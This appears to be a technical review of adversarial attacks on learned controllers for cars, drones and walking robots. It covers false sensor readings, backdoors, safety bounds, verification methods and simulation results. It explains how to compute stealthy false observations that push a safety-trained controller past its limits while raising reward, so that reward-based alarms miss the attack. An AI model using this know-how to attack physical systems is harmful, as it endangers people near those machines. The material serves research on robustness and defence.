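# Adversarial attacks on learned controllers and the safety violations they cause in trajectory tracking

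## Learned controllers, trajectory tracking and the ways to attack them

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands, such as how far to turn a wheel or how fast to spin a rotor. A learned controller learns the rule for this from data or by trial and error, rather than using equations an engineer worked out by hand, and the rule is often a neural network. Much of the work on learned controllers concerns trajectory tracking, which means making a car, drone or robot follow a reference path or speed over time. An adversarial attack on such a controller is deliberate interference, usually small, that makes the machine leave its path, go too fast, fall or hit something.

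In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to drive a small robot car around an indoor track. At each time step, the network receives 128 numbers that summarise the camera image, plus the measured speed and turning rate. In 20 runs without interference, the car never left the track. When the researchers added a small, calculated error to all these inputs at every step, it left the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically within the first third of the run. Random errors with the same maximum size caused no exits in five runs. Five runs is a small sample, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

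### The feedback loop

The reference *r* states where the machine should be at each moment, or how fast it should be going. Sensors deliver a measurement *y* of the machine's true state *x*. The controller, written π, turns the measurement and the reference into a command *u*, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure again. Meanwhile disturbances *d*, such as wind, a slope or a shove, also move the machine. In symbols, with *t* counting time steps:

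uₜ = π(yₜ, rₜ),  xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, dₜ),  yₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ₊₁)

Here *f* stands for the physics of the machine and *h* for its sensors. The measurement goes back into the controller, so engineers call this a feedback loop. Feedback lets the controller correct for disturbances it didn't predict, just as a driver watching the speedometer can hold a planned speed without a wind forecast. A driver who instead followed accelerator settings chosen the night before would miss that speed as soon as the wind differed from the forecast.

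Tracking error, e = r − x, is the difference between the machine's reference position r and its actual position x. To score a whole run, researchers add up the size of this error over time or take its root mean square. Disturbance rejection means keeping the error small despite outside forces. A good controller tracks the reference and rejects disturbances by quickly correcting any deviation the measurements show. This also makes it open to attack, because it corrects a false deviation just as quickly as a real one.

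### Four ways learning enters the loop

The simplest way to train a controller is to have it imitate an existing one. In *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026) started from a textbook rule for a two-wheeled robot. The rule sets forward speed in proportion to the tracking error straight ahead, and turning rate in proportion to the error to the side. They used it to drive a simulated robot to 200 random targets, logged about 100,000 situations with the wheel speeds the rule produced, and trained a four-layer network to reproduce those speeds. On a test path the network's summed tracking error was 57.84, against 54.82 for the original, so it was about 5 per cent worse but close enough to replace the rule. The network has no advantage over a rule this simple, but imitation is useful when the original is a human driver or a calculation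 too slow to run on board.

Reinforcement learning trains a network, here called a policy, without a teacher. A program tries out commands, mostly in simulation, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts the policy to collect more reward. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacked walking controllers trained this way for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Designers usually vary noise, pushes and physical properties at random during training, so that the policy copes with a real machine that differs from the simulated one. This helps the policy handle conditions that arise by chance, but an attacker looks for a sequence of conditions that random variation almost never produces.

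An otherwise conventional controller can also have one learned component. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses a network to estimate the force of the wind on a drone so that the controller can cancel it. From 12 minutes of flight data in six wind conditions, the network learned a set of patterns common to all winds. In flight, a separate rule updates only the coefficients that mix those patterns, which is fast enough to follow a gust. In wind-tunnel tests at up to 12.1 metres per second, the average tracking error was 66 per cent smaller than with a standard nonlinear controller, and 42 and 35 per cent smaller than with two adaptive ones. The drone could fly through gates slightly wider than itself.

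Finally, a controller may keep its classical formula and learn only its gains from data. Gains are the constants that set how strongly the controller corrects errors; in Younesi and colleagues' rule they are 0.2 for forward speed and 3 for turning. An optimiser can choose them by comparing recorded or trial runs and keeping the gains with the smallest tracking error. The resulting controller looks like a textbook one and has few parameters for an engineer to inspect, but anyone who can alter the runs can shift the gains.

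### Why poor tracking is not yet a safety violation

Safety needs a separate measure from tracking error. A delivery robot that arrives ten seconds late can have a large tracking error throughout its trip without hurting anyone, while a drone that strays a few centimetres inside a narrow gate can break a rotor. A safety violation is an event that breaks a stated limit, such as a collision, a fall, exceeding a speed limit or leaving a corridor. The safety cost counts these events, usually one per time step in which a violation occurs. In two of the simulated tasks that Fan and colleagues used, for example, the safety cost of a time step is 1 if the vehicle is more than 2 units from the centre line or moves faster than 1.5 units, and 0 otherwise.

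Safe reinforcement learning builds this count into training. Its standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken, not on the earlier history. At each step the policy earns a reward *r* for progress on the task and, separately, incurs a cost *c* for violations. Training then looks for the policy with

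the highest expected total reward J_r, subject to an expected total cost J_c ≤ d,

where *d* here is the permitted cost, not a disturbance, and later steps count for slightly less than earlier ones. The limit holds on average, so a policy can satisfy it and still violate now and then. Fan and colleagues trained their robot car to exceed its speed limit in at most 5 per cent of steps, and with no attack at all it did so in 4.2 per cent. "Safe" in this literature means within a budget, and a policy that has used most of its budget leaves little room for error.

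Reward and cost stay separate because a higher reward cannot make up for a higher cost. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle rewarded for reaching its goal fast, where losing some of that reward is not comparable to hitting an obstacle. The distinction also matters to an attacker. Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning tried to lower the reward, which may only slow down a machine whose reward depends mostly on matching a commanded speed. Shi and colleagues therefore trained their attack to make the robot fall rather than to lower its reward.

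The cost can also miss safety violations, because it counts only what its designer included. In a driving simulation that Fan and colleagues used, only speeds above 10 km/h add to the cost. A collision or a departure from the road ends the run and adds nothing. An attack that makes the car crash early can therefore produce a lower total cost than one that only makes it speed for the full distance. For this reason, the researchers also report violations per step and the share of runs that end early. On the real track, they added a cost to each run for the steps the car could no longer drive.

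Some designers try to combine the two goals. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) first compute regions along a planned path from which the machine can still finish safely despite disturbances. They then train the tracking network to steer through those regions. Their assurance for the trained network is statistical, based on how often the controller succeeds under the tested conditions, which an attacker can change.

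### Where an attacker can act

The most studied attacks on a running machine target its measurements. Liu and colleagues define an observation attack as one that alters the measurements the controller receives without altering the true state. For example, a car's controller might receive coordinates that differ from the car's actual position. The attacker may deceive a sensor or compromise the software between the sensor and the controller. Fan and colleagues assumed compromised software and did not try to fool the camera itself.

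An attacker can also change the reference that the controller follows. A controller given a malicious speed command may track it perfectly, so the tracking error stays small while the robot moves toward danger. Another attack adds a signal to the actuator commands after the controller has computed them. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) studies a simulated vehicle whose acceleration and turning commands always carry some random noise, which can hide a false signal. With the same vehicle, *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) computes the worst signal that an attacker who knows the control rule could add, and some of the resulting paths enter a forbidden region. An attacker with no access to the electronics can still disrupt the robot with a well-timed push, which the controller may have no sensor to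 measure directly.

An attacker can also act in two ways before the machine starts. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the examples from which the controller learns. The attacker can also tamper with the controller file, which holds the program and network weights that the manufacturer ships or updates remotely. Younesi and colleagues did this with a backdoor, hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen condition occurs, so the attacker needs no contact with the robot on the day it fails.

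### The attacker's budget, knowledge and goal

Without some restriction, an observation attack would prove very little, because no controller can work if all its measurements are invented. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make to each input:

ỹ = y + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) calls this the standard model for small, bounded sensor errors. Budgets are hard to compare across studies because ε depends on the units of measurement, so 0.05 in one study may be a larger disturbance than 0.1 in another. Fan and colleagues used budgets between 0.003 and 0.007 in their driving simulator and up to 0.20 in other tasks. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, sent a simulated taxiing aircraft off its runway with a budget of 0.021 on low-resolution camera images. The limit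 also applies to each input separately, so an attacker who can shift 130 inputs at once has more room than a single small ε suggests. For pushes and commands, Shi and colleagues limit the rate of change as well as the size, since any controller would fail under a force of 10,000 newtons on a 50-kilogram robot and the test would be uninformative.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the controller's internals, including the network's weights, and can use them to calculate the network's gradient. The gradient gives the direction in which to move each input for the greatest effect, and the attacker can take a series of small steps in that direction while staying within the budget. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and, in NIST's scheme, usually relies on queries instead, submitting inputs to the model and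 observing the outputs.

Fan and colleagues' attacker does without queries too. It starts from 20 recorded runs of safe driving and some practice in a copy of the task. From these it builds a surrogate, the attacker's own model, which stands in for the victim controller while the attacker computes the error to inject. The word "black-box" thus covers attackers with quite different means, as the requirements that Fan and colleagues list make plain:

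| Type of observation attack | Controller's internals | Queries to the controller | Recorded safe runs | Practice in a copy of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | No | No | No | No |
| Greatest change in the command | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Highest safety cost or reward (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, with its estimates of future cost and reward | Yes | No | No |
| Surrogate fitted to the controller's answers | No | Yes | No | No |
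| Surrogate learned from safe runs (Fan and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attacker seeks any wrong output, for instance the command that differs most from the one the controller would otherwise have issued. Such an attack may do no harm, because a very different command can still be safe, as an abrupt and needless stop often is. A targeted attacker steers the output towards a chosen value. In one of Rober and colleagues' closed-loop simulations of a targeted attack, a vehicle follows a circular path inside a square area, and a network estimates its position from its distances to four landmarks. The attacker falsifies the distances so that the estimate moves towards the centre of the circle. The controller, which is not itself learned, responds correctly to the false position by steering outwards, and the real vehicle drifts towards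 the edge of the safe area.

### Why an error in a loop differs from a wrong label

When a controller issues a wrong command, the machine moves and the next measurement changes, whereas an image classifier's mistake does not affect how it classifies the next image. *ARB4WM* (2026) notes that perturbations in reinforcement learning can change actions, future states and accumulated returns. Feedback can also correct the error, since a robot nudged off its path will normally steer back. Whether a short attack does lasting damage therefore has to be measured.

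Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, tested whether a simulated robot arm could recover after an attack ended. A vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, controlled the arm. The researchers placed a small calculated patch in the camera images, removed it after a set time, and let the same policy continue with clean images and the same number of steps left. After about two seconds of attack, only 36.2 per cent of runs could still complete the task, compared with all runs without interference. When the researchers instead gave the arm movement errors of matching size in random directions, 89.9 per cent of runs recovered.

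Wu and colleagues tested random errors that kept the same direction throughout a run, so that they could not cancel out, and 87.0 per cent of runs still recovered. The size and persistence of the errors therefore explain little of the damage, most of which came from where the attack pushed the arm. Damage should persist in the same way in vehicles, since any machine with a position carries its last error into the next step, but the percentages will not carry over, because an arm that has pushed an object out of reach has a harder problem than a car slightly off its line.

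An attack can cause a failure without producing any dramatic error. In attacks on another family of robot policies, *BadWAM* (2026) reports that failed runs often started plausibly and then drifted away from the task, with much larger accumulated shifts in action than successful runs. A monitor that looks only for a single absurd command could miss such a failure. Because the effects of errors can accumulate, accuracy on single images is also a poor guide to safety. A car can stay in its lane despite misreading the markings in many scattered frames, yet leave the road after misreading a few in a row at the start of a bend. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, recommends judging perception by whether its errors lead to unsafe plans or physical actions.

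## Theory: how a small input error becomes a safety violation

Take a robot that should follow a straight line, and let x be its distance from the line in metres, positive to the left. Ten times a second the controller sets a sideways speed u, so each step moves the robot by 0.1u:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1uₜ,  uₜ = −2(xₜ + δₜ)

The gain is 2, and δₜ is the error that an attacker adds to the measured position. Substituting the second equation into the first gives xₜ₊₁ = 0.8xₜ − 0.2δₜ. Without an attack, δₜ is zero and each step removes a fifth of the remaining deviation.

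Suppose the attacker adds a constant 0.10 m to the measured position. The robot settles where the measured position is zero, which is 0.10 m to the right of the line. It covers 89 per cent of that distance in the first second, and after eight steps it would hit a wall 0.08 m from the line. Once the robot has settled, the measured tracking error is zero, so a monitor that relies on the same sensor raises no alarm.

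If the error keeps its size but takes a random sign at each step, its effects mostly cancel. The root-mean-square deviation is then 0.2 × 0.10/√(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.033 m, a third of the deviation from the constant error. This is one reason random errors had so little effect on Fan and colleagues' robot car.

A neural network has no single gain. Close to any one measurement, though, it behaves roughly like a gain equal to its local slope g, the change in the command per unit change in the measurement. With g in place of 2, the linearised loop is

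xₜ₊₁ = (1 − 0.1g)xₜ − 0.1gδₜ

and deviations shrink only if 1 − 0.1g lies between −1 and 1, which means a slope between 0 and 20. Above 20 every correction overshoots by more than the deviation it was meant to remove, and the robot swings ever wider with no attacker at all. (In a real machine the swings stop growing when the motors reach their limits.) A slope just under 20 is stable, but it gives an attacker much more to work with:

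| Error of 0.10 m in the measured position | Deviation with slope 2 | Deviation with slope 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Random sign (root mean square) | 0.033 m | 0.30 m |
| Sign reversed at every step | 0.011 m | 0.90 m |

The most damaging error therefore depends on the loop. Reversing the sign does little against the gentle controller but makes the error nine times larger against the steep one. A network can also be gentle almost everywhere and steep in one narrow region that ordinary driving rarely reaches, and an attacker can search for that region.

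The Lipschitz constant L of a controller is an upper bound on its slope anywhere:

|π(a) − π(b)| ≤ L·|a − b| for all measurements a and b

An error of at most ε can then change any single command by at most Lε. A small L limits the attacker's effect, but it also limits the controller's response to real deviations. With L = 0, the command never changes, so the robot corrects neither real deviations nor false ones. A small L also doesn't help against the constant error, which moved the robot by the full 0.10 m at both slopes. A controller with no other source of position information can't avoid that shift.

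### Why the best policy sits on its safety limit

Whether a shift of this kind breaks a limit depends on how much room the policy leaves. Liu and colleagues studied this for safe reinforcement learning, with κ as the permitted safety cost. They rate an observation attack, which here shows the policy a false state, by its effect on the expected cost J_c and the expected reward J_r:

effectiveness = J_c with the attack − J_c without it

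stealth = J_r with the attack − J_r without it

An attack is defined as effective if it raises the cost and stealthy if it does not lower performance. Under this definition, an effective attack need not break the safety limit. For example, an attack that raises the cost from 2 to 4 under a limit of 5 is effective. The definition of stealth allows performance to improve because operators tend to set alarms only for poor performance. They would notice a car that arrives late, but usually not one that arrives early.

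Their central idea is the tempting policy, one that earns more reward than the best policy within the limit. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no policy within it can earn more than the best one. If a robot is rewarded for speed but has a speed limit, for example, the tempting policies are those that exceed the limit. Some problems have no tempting policies. In those problems, the limit doesn't lower the highest reward a policy can earn, so ordinary reinforcement learning is enough.

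If tempting policies exist, the best permitted policy has an expected cost equal to the limit. For example, suppose the limit is 10, the best permitted policy has a cost of 4 and a reward of 100, and a tempting policy has a cost of 34 and a reward of 130. Choosing between them at random before each run, with a one-in-five chance of using the tempting policy, gives an expected cost of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 34 = 10, which is permitted, and an expected reward of 106. The policy with a cost of 4 was therefore not the best, and the same argument rules out any cost below the limit.

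The argument requires that a policy be allowed to choose its behavior at random at the start of a run and keep to it throughout, although Liu and colleagues expect the result to hold in most environments without this assumption. It also concerns averages over many runs and the exactly optimal policy, which training only approximates. The policies they attacked had almost no safety cost before the attack, but a policy with a low cost can still operate close to the safety limit. For example, a car that always drives just under the speed limit has a cost of zero, and a slight error in its measured speed is enough to put it over.

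Tempting policies also explain how an attack that looks harmless can violate the safety limit. The attacker picks the false states that make the victim earn the most reward. The victim's policy still assigns a command to each true state when it is fed false ones, so the result is itself a policy. If it earns more than the best policy that stays within the limit, it is a tempting policy and must break the limit. The attacker doesn't need to estimate the safety cost, and the task appears to go better than usual.

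The guarantee holds only if the perturbation budget is large enough to raise the reward and the victim is already optimal. If the victim earns a reward of 90 and the best safe policy earns 100, an attack could raise the victim's reward to 98 without any violation. Liu and colleagues therefore also define an attack that maximises the safety cost directly.

For either goal, the strongest attacker needs no randomness, because once the policy is fixed, choosing false states is itself a Markov decision process, and such a process always has a deterministic optimal solution. In practice, the attacker follows the gradient to a false state whose command has the highest predicted future cost or reward. The attacker evaluates that command from the true state, because the machine is in that state.

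### What the bounds on the damage are worth

Liu and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the harm from a single false observation, with correct observations ever after. It uses a Lipschitz constant of a different kind. Their policies choose commands at random from a distribution, so L limits how fast the probabilities change with the observation. They measure that change by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of commands. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound is

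increase in expected cost ≤ 2Lε(pC + γC/(1 − γ))

Here C is the highest cost of one step, and p is the highest probability, over all commands, of entering an unsafe state in the next step. The discount factor γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before.

A false observation within the budget changes the command probabilities by at most Lε in total variation, so the absolute changes sum to at most 2Lε. The proof multiplies this sum by the worst cost that could follow any command, which is an expected cost of pC in the next step and the maximum cost C in every step after that.

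With L = 1, ε = 0.05, p = 0.1, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1 × (0.1 + 99) = 9.91. The highest possible total cost is C/(1 − γ) = 100, which a machine reaches if it violates a limit at every step forever. A single false observation can therefore cause at most about a tenth of the highest possible total cost.

The true figure is probably far lower. Of the 99.1 in the bracket, 99 comes from assuming that the machine violates its limit at every later step, even though the controller is receiving correct observations again and feedback usually prevents this. The factor 2 is also unnecessary because costs are never negative, and without it the bound falls to 4.96. Liu and colleagues take the term with p as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. That is sensible advice, but p barely changes the bound, which is 9.90 when p = 0 and 10 when p = 1.

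For an attack on every step of a run, their bound on the total cost is

κ + 2LεC(1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²)(p + γ/(1 − γ))

where p is now the largest value over all states. The same numbers give κ + 20,613. As the total can't exceed 100 anyway, the bound is empty here, and even with κ = 0 it drops below 100 only when Lε is under about 0.0025. Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because it reduces to κ when ε or L is zero. That is correct, but it doesn't make the bound close for an attack of realistic size.

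Many controllers in use do not satisfy the smoothness assumption. If a controller is deterministic, any two different commands have a total variation distance of 1, however close they are, so no finite L exists unless the command never changes. L = 1 is optimistic even for random policies. A policy that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a command with slope g has L ≈ 0.4g/σ. The robot at the start of this section, with g = 2 and σ = 0.1, would have L ≈ 8, which would raise the bound for one false observation from 9.91 to 79.

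The other assumptions narrow the result further. The policy must respond to the current observation alone, which rules out controllers that filter measurements over time. The bound covers only false observations, not pushes, false references or altered commands, and poisoned training needs separate theorems. Like the cost limit, the bound applies only on average over runs. The formulas show which quantities matter, above all the product of slope and budget, but an engineer could not use them to certify a machine.

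### The smallest error that can cause a violation

For an engineer, it is more useful to know the smallest sensor error that could make a given controller fail from a given starting point. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish et al., 2024) computes this for networks that choose from a short list of commands, such as "turn left" or "turn right".

The method builds a tree of possible futures. The root is the starting state, and each branch is a command that leads to the state it produces. The command that the network would choose from the true measurement needs no error. For every other command, a verification program determines whether any error up to a given size would make the network choose it. By repeating this check with larger and smaller sizes, the method finds the smallest error that would produce each command, to within 0.01 per cent of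 the sensor's range.

The search rates each path by the largest error along it and always extends the path with the lowest rating. It stops when a path reaches an unsafe state. No other path to an unsafe state can have a smaller maximum, because the search would have followed it to the end first. If the search stops early, the level reached so far is still a proven lower bound on the error needed to cause a violation from that start. The search can also run backwards from a collision until it finds a safe state from which the collision could have begun.

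Krish and colleagues tested four simulated systems and counted only starting states from which the system would have stayed safe without interference. The errors in the last column are percentages of each sensor's range.

| System | Task | Number of commands | Violation | Smallest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Steer an aircraft clear of another | 5 | Less than 500 feet apart | 0.6% |
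| Dubins Rejoin | Keep an aircraft in formation with a leader | 16 | Less than 150 feet apart | 7.2% |
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 2 | Pole tilts over 12 degrees, or cart goes too far | 1.6% |
| LunarLander | Land a spacecraft on a pad | 4 | Touches down off the pad or drifts too far sideways | 0.1% |

Failures below 1 per cent of the range thus occurred in two of the four systems. These percentages can make large errors look small because the sensor ranges are wide. For ACAS Xu, 0.6 per cent is 385 feet in the measured distance to the other aircraft, which is significant when the violation begins at 500 feet. For Dubins Rejoin, 7.2 per cent is about 72 feet.

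No system failed after an error at a single step. In the two aircraft tasks, most unsafe paths needed false readings in over three quarters of their steps, while most unsafe paths for the cart and the lander needed them in fewer than half. This fits the simple loop above, where feedback removes the effect of one false reading, so an attacker has to keep supplying them. The largest error tended to come close to the violation for ACAS Xu and CartPole, but it often came at the start for the lander and the other aircraft task, where a defence that checks only the last steps would miss it.

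Knowing the exact minimum also lets engineers judge practical attacks. On CartPole, an attack that trains a second network to mislead the first began to succeed at an error of 1.65 per cent, close to the true minimum of 1.6 per cent, though it needed 2.5 per cent to succeed every time. Two gradient-based attacks that select when to alter the input first succeeded at 13.2 and 14.7 per cent. An engineer who tested the controller with only those two would have overestimated its tolerance about eightfold.

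The guarantee holds only for one starting state, the simulated physics and a limited number of steps. CartPole runs ended after 15 steps, and a longer run might fail with a smaller error. To cover many starting states, the researchers sample them with an optimiser, so the smallest error found to cause a failure across those states is not guaranteed to be the true minimum.

The method is limited most by the number of possible paths. A controller that chooses between two commands can follow 32,768 paths in 15 steps. With 16 commands it can follow more than 10¹⁸, and the method works only if it can ignore nearly all of them. Most tracking controllers output a continuous speed or angle instead of choosing from a list. When the researchers fed the false readings for Dubins Rejoin to the original, continuous version of that controller, the aircraft came near the collision distance but never crossed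 it.

### Verifying the whole loop

For continuous commands, researchers compute the set of states the system could reach instead of following single paths. Suppose the robot from the start of this section begins within 0.05 m of its line and the attacker can add any error up to 0.10 m. After one step the robot must be within 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06 m of the line, after two steps within 0.068 m, and it always stays within 0.10 m. If the walls are 0.12 m from the line, this proves the loop is safe against every attack with an error of up to 0.10 m.

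The band of 0.10 m on either side is an invariant set, a region that the machine can't leave once inside. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) was an early attempt to find such regions for neural controllers under a lasting attack. It combined bounds on the network's output with robust control theory.

Verifiers usually can't compute the exact set of reachable states for a real network and nonlinear physics. As the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, they instead compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. The controller is safe if this larger set stays clear of the unsafe region. Otherwise, the controller may be unsafe, or the set may be too large. The excess grows with each step because each new set is computed from the whole previous set, including states the machine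 could never reach. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that this was often a serious problem for early methods.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) reduces the surplus by working backwards on a grid of states. For each grid point, the method computes how close to failure the worst possible sequence of errors could bring the machine. In a test with a simulated rover and a neural controller, the region that an established verifier called NNV marked as unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one this method marked, and the gap widened in longer runs. In another rover test, 10,000 random trials from each grid point missed many of the unsafe states that the method found, so random testing alone can make a controller look safer than it is.

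They also examined an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula with two gains uses those estimates to steer. The aircraft was provably safe as long as the network's errors stayed within bounds that contained 99.68 per cent of the errors on a set of test images. With bounds that contained 99.7 per cent, the proof failed for the original gains but succeeded for others. One unsafe choice of gains made the steering react so strongly to the estimated sideways position that a wrong estimate made the aircraft overcorrect and leave the runway. A steep slope has a similar effect in the simple loop.

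However, the percentage describes errors on ordinary simulated images, and an attacker is not limited to those. To cover an attack on the camera pixels, such as the one by Rober and colleagues, a proof would have to start with a limit on the pixel changes and derive the largest position error they could cause.

When a safety proof fails, blocking the last command before the crash often comes too late, since a car may already be going too fast to brake in time. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) therefore searches backwards from the possible violation for an earlier command that would have avoided it. Its controllers divide the state space into a finite number of cells with one command each, so an engineer can change the command in a few cells and leave the rest alone.

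One of their controllers steered a simulated car through 1,000 trial runs without an unsafe event, yet the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. The repair took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells. The test runs almost never visited several of the repaired regions, so the danger may have been real but rare, or may have come from extra states in the computed sets. In a second task, where one car follows another, the researchers repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never cause a rear-end collision. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

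These proofs assume correct measurements. An attacker who shifts a reading into a neighbouring cell makes the controller issue a command that the proof does not cover for the true state. A safety certificate must therefore specify which measurement errors it covers, and one that covers none does not guarantee safety under an observation attack.

In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) search for cases that violate a robustness condition, train the controller on them, and then verify the finished controller. The regions they certified were up to 78 times as large as the region certified by a matrix-inequality method that they derived for comparison.

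In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train tracking controllers to be contracting, which means that any two paths of the machine get closer together over time. The simple loop is contracting when 1 − 0.1g is between −1 and 1. For a quadrotor drone model with ten state variables, they obtained a controller and a verified region in under ten minutes of training.

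Not every learned certificate is a proof. In *Neural-NPV Control*, Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026) also train a controller together with a function meant to show its stability, but they check the result by sampling. The first stage of training ends once fewer than 1 per cent of the deliberately difficult samples violate the condition and no new ones are being found. That may be good enough for random disturbances, but an attacker would look for the remaining violations.

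Most of these results still apply only to controllers smaller than those in the attack studies. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats a quadrotor with six state variables and a controller with two layers of 32 neurons. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis to reduce the computation required. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for set-based methods at controllers with hundreds of neurons. For motion planners with millions of neurons, it leaves the planner unverified and proves that a small tracking controller keeps the machine close to the planned path. Fan and colleagues' robot car, with its 130 inputs, remains well outside the range of the examples verified in these papers.

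## Simulation studies: false observations that make safety-trained controllers break limits

Researchers can test a controller that is too large to verify by attacking it in simulation, where a crash does no physical damage. A successful attack proves that a violation is possible in the simulated task. If the attack fails, the controller may still be vulnerable to a better one.

### How an attacker computes a false observation

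Suppose a car should drive at 1.46 metres per second and must not exceed 1.50. Its controller sets the acceleration to twice the difference between 1.46 and the measured speed. The car is driving at 1.46. An attacker wants it to break the limit and can shift the measured speed by up to 0.05.

The attacker needs an objective J that measures how useful a command is for the attack. Here J can be the acceleration. A higher measured speed lowers the acceleration, so the gradient of J points towards lower readings. The attacker lowers the reading by a small step, say 0.02, to 1.44, then recomputes the gradient and lowers the reading again, to 1.42. The next step would give 1.40, which is outside the budget, so the attacker clips it to 1.41. If the attacker repeats this at every time step, the car settles at 1.51 while its controller measures exactly 1.46.

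With a neural network π and many inputs, the procedure is the same:

ỹ ← clip(ỹ + η · ∂J(π(ỹ))/∂ỹ), starting from the true measurement y

Here η is the step size, and "clip" keeps each input between yᵢ − ε and yᵢ + ε. Liu and colleagues write the formula with a minus sign, which would minimise the objective. They allow up to 200 steps per observation and stop early once neither the observation nor the objective changes much. They report that the search takes less than 10 milliseconds, fast enough for a controller that acts 50 times a second.

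The choice of objective decides whether the attack is dangerous. If the car in the example earns reward for speed, the four common objectives give these results:

| Objective | First false reading | Speed at which the car settles | Limit of 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change of command | 1.41 or 1.51 | 1.51 or 1.41 | Broken or kept |
| Lowest reward | 1.51 | 1.41 | Kept |
| Highest safety cost | 1.41 | 1.51 | Broken |
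| Highest reward | 1.41 | 1.51 | Broken |

Both false readings change the acceleration by 0.1, so an attacker who only wants the largest change has no reason to prefer the dangerous one.

The last two objectives also rely on estimates of future cost or reward. The method Liu and colleagues used to train their victim controllers does not produce these estimates, so they trained separate networks to do so. An attacker who had stolen only the controller file would have to learn the estimates from runs of the task.

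### Simulated cars, drones and walking robots

In 2022, Liu and colleagues compared these objectives on a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" robot, all trained with the same safe reinforcement learning method. In the Run tasks, the machine earns reward for progress towards a distant target. Each time step outside two boundary lines counts as one violation, and each time step over the speed limit counts as another. In the Circle tasks, the machine earns reward for moving fast along a circle, but parts of the circle lie outside a permitted strip, and each time step outside the strip counts as one violation. Training allowed an average of 5 violations per run.

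The table gives the average safety cost per run, with the reward in brackets, over 50 runs for each of five trained controllers.

| Task | Budget ε | No attack | Random error | Largest change | Highest cost | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 0.2 (561) | 16.7 (553) | 0.0 (501) | 184.0 (625) | 184.1 (625) |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 0.0 (346) | 20.5 (347) | 48.3 (351) | 79.0 (340) | 78.8 (359) |
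| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 1.3 (703) | 2.2 (700) | 7.1 (692) | 65.6 (693) | 120.7 (714) |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 1.3 (447) | 29.6 (404) | 4.9 (181) | 38.6 (248) | 89.2 (296) |
| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 4.6 (707) | 14.3 (659) | 42.0 (265) | 24.1 (153) | 20.0 (122) |
| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 4.5 (187) | 4.9 (184) | 4.9 (178) | 67.4 (186) | 80.6 (232) |

A Car-Run lasts 200 steps, so a cost of 184 means that the car was in violation for most of the run, yet its reward rose by 11 per cent. The attack that sought the largest change of command lowered the reward by 11 per cent and caused almost no violations. An alarm triggered by a 10 per cent fall in average reward would therefore have missed the attack that kept the car in violation and detected only the one that did little harm.

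Liu and colleagues explain why an operator might rely on such an alarm. Speed and distance to the goal are easy to measure throughout a run, whereas a safety signal is often a yes-or-no event, such as a collision, that appears only after the harm is done. They also tested an attack that lowers the reward directly, and it did not raise the average cost in the four tasks for which they report results.

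A drop in reward can still sometimes warn of an attack. In Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, even the attack meant to raise the reward lowered it, from 447 to 296 and from 707 to 122. The result about tempting policies assumes that the attacker succeeds in raising the reward. In practice the attacker follows learned estimates, which can be wrong, especially once the attack has moved the machine into situations that were rare in training. A drone that earns only 122 has probably stopped flying its circle, and its low cost of 20 may reflect how the task counts violations more than how safely the drone behaves.

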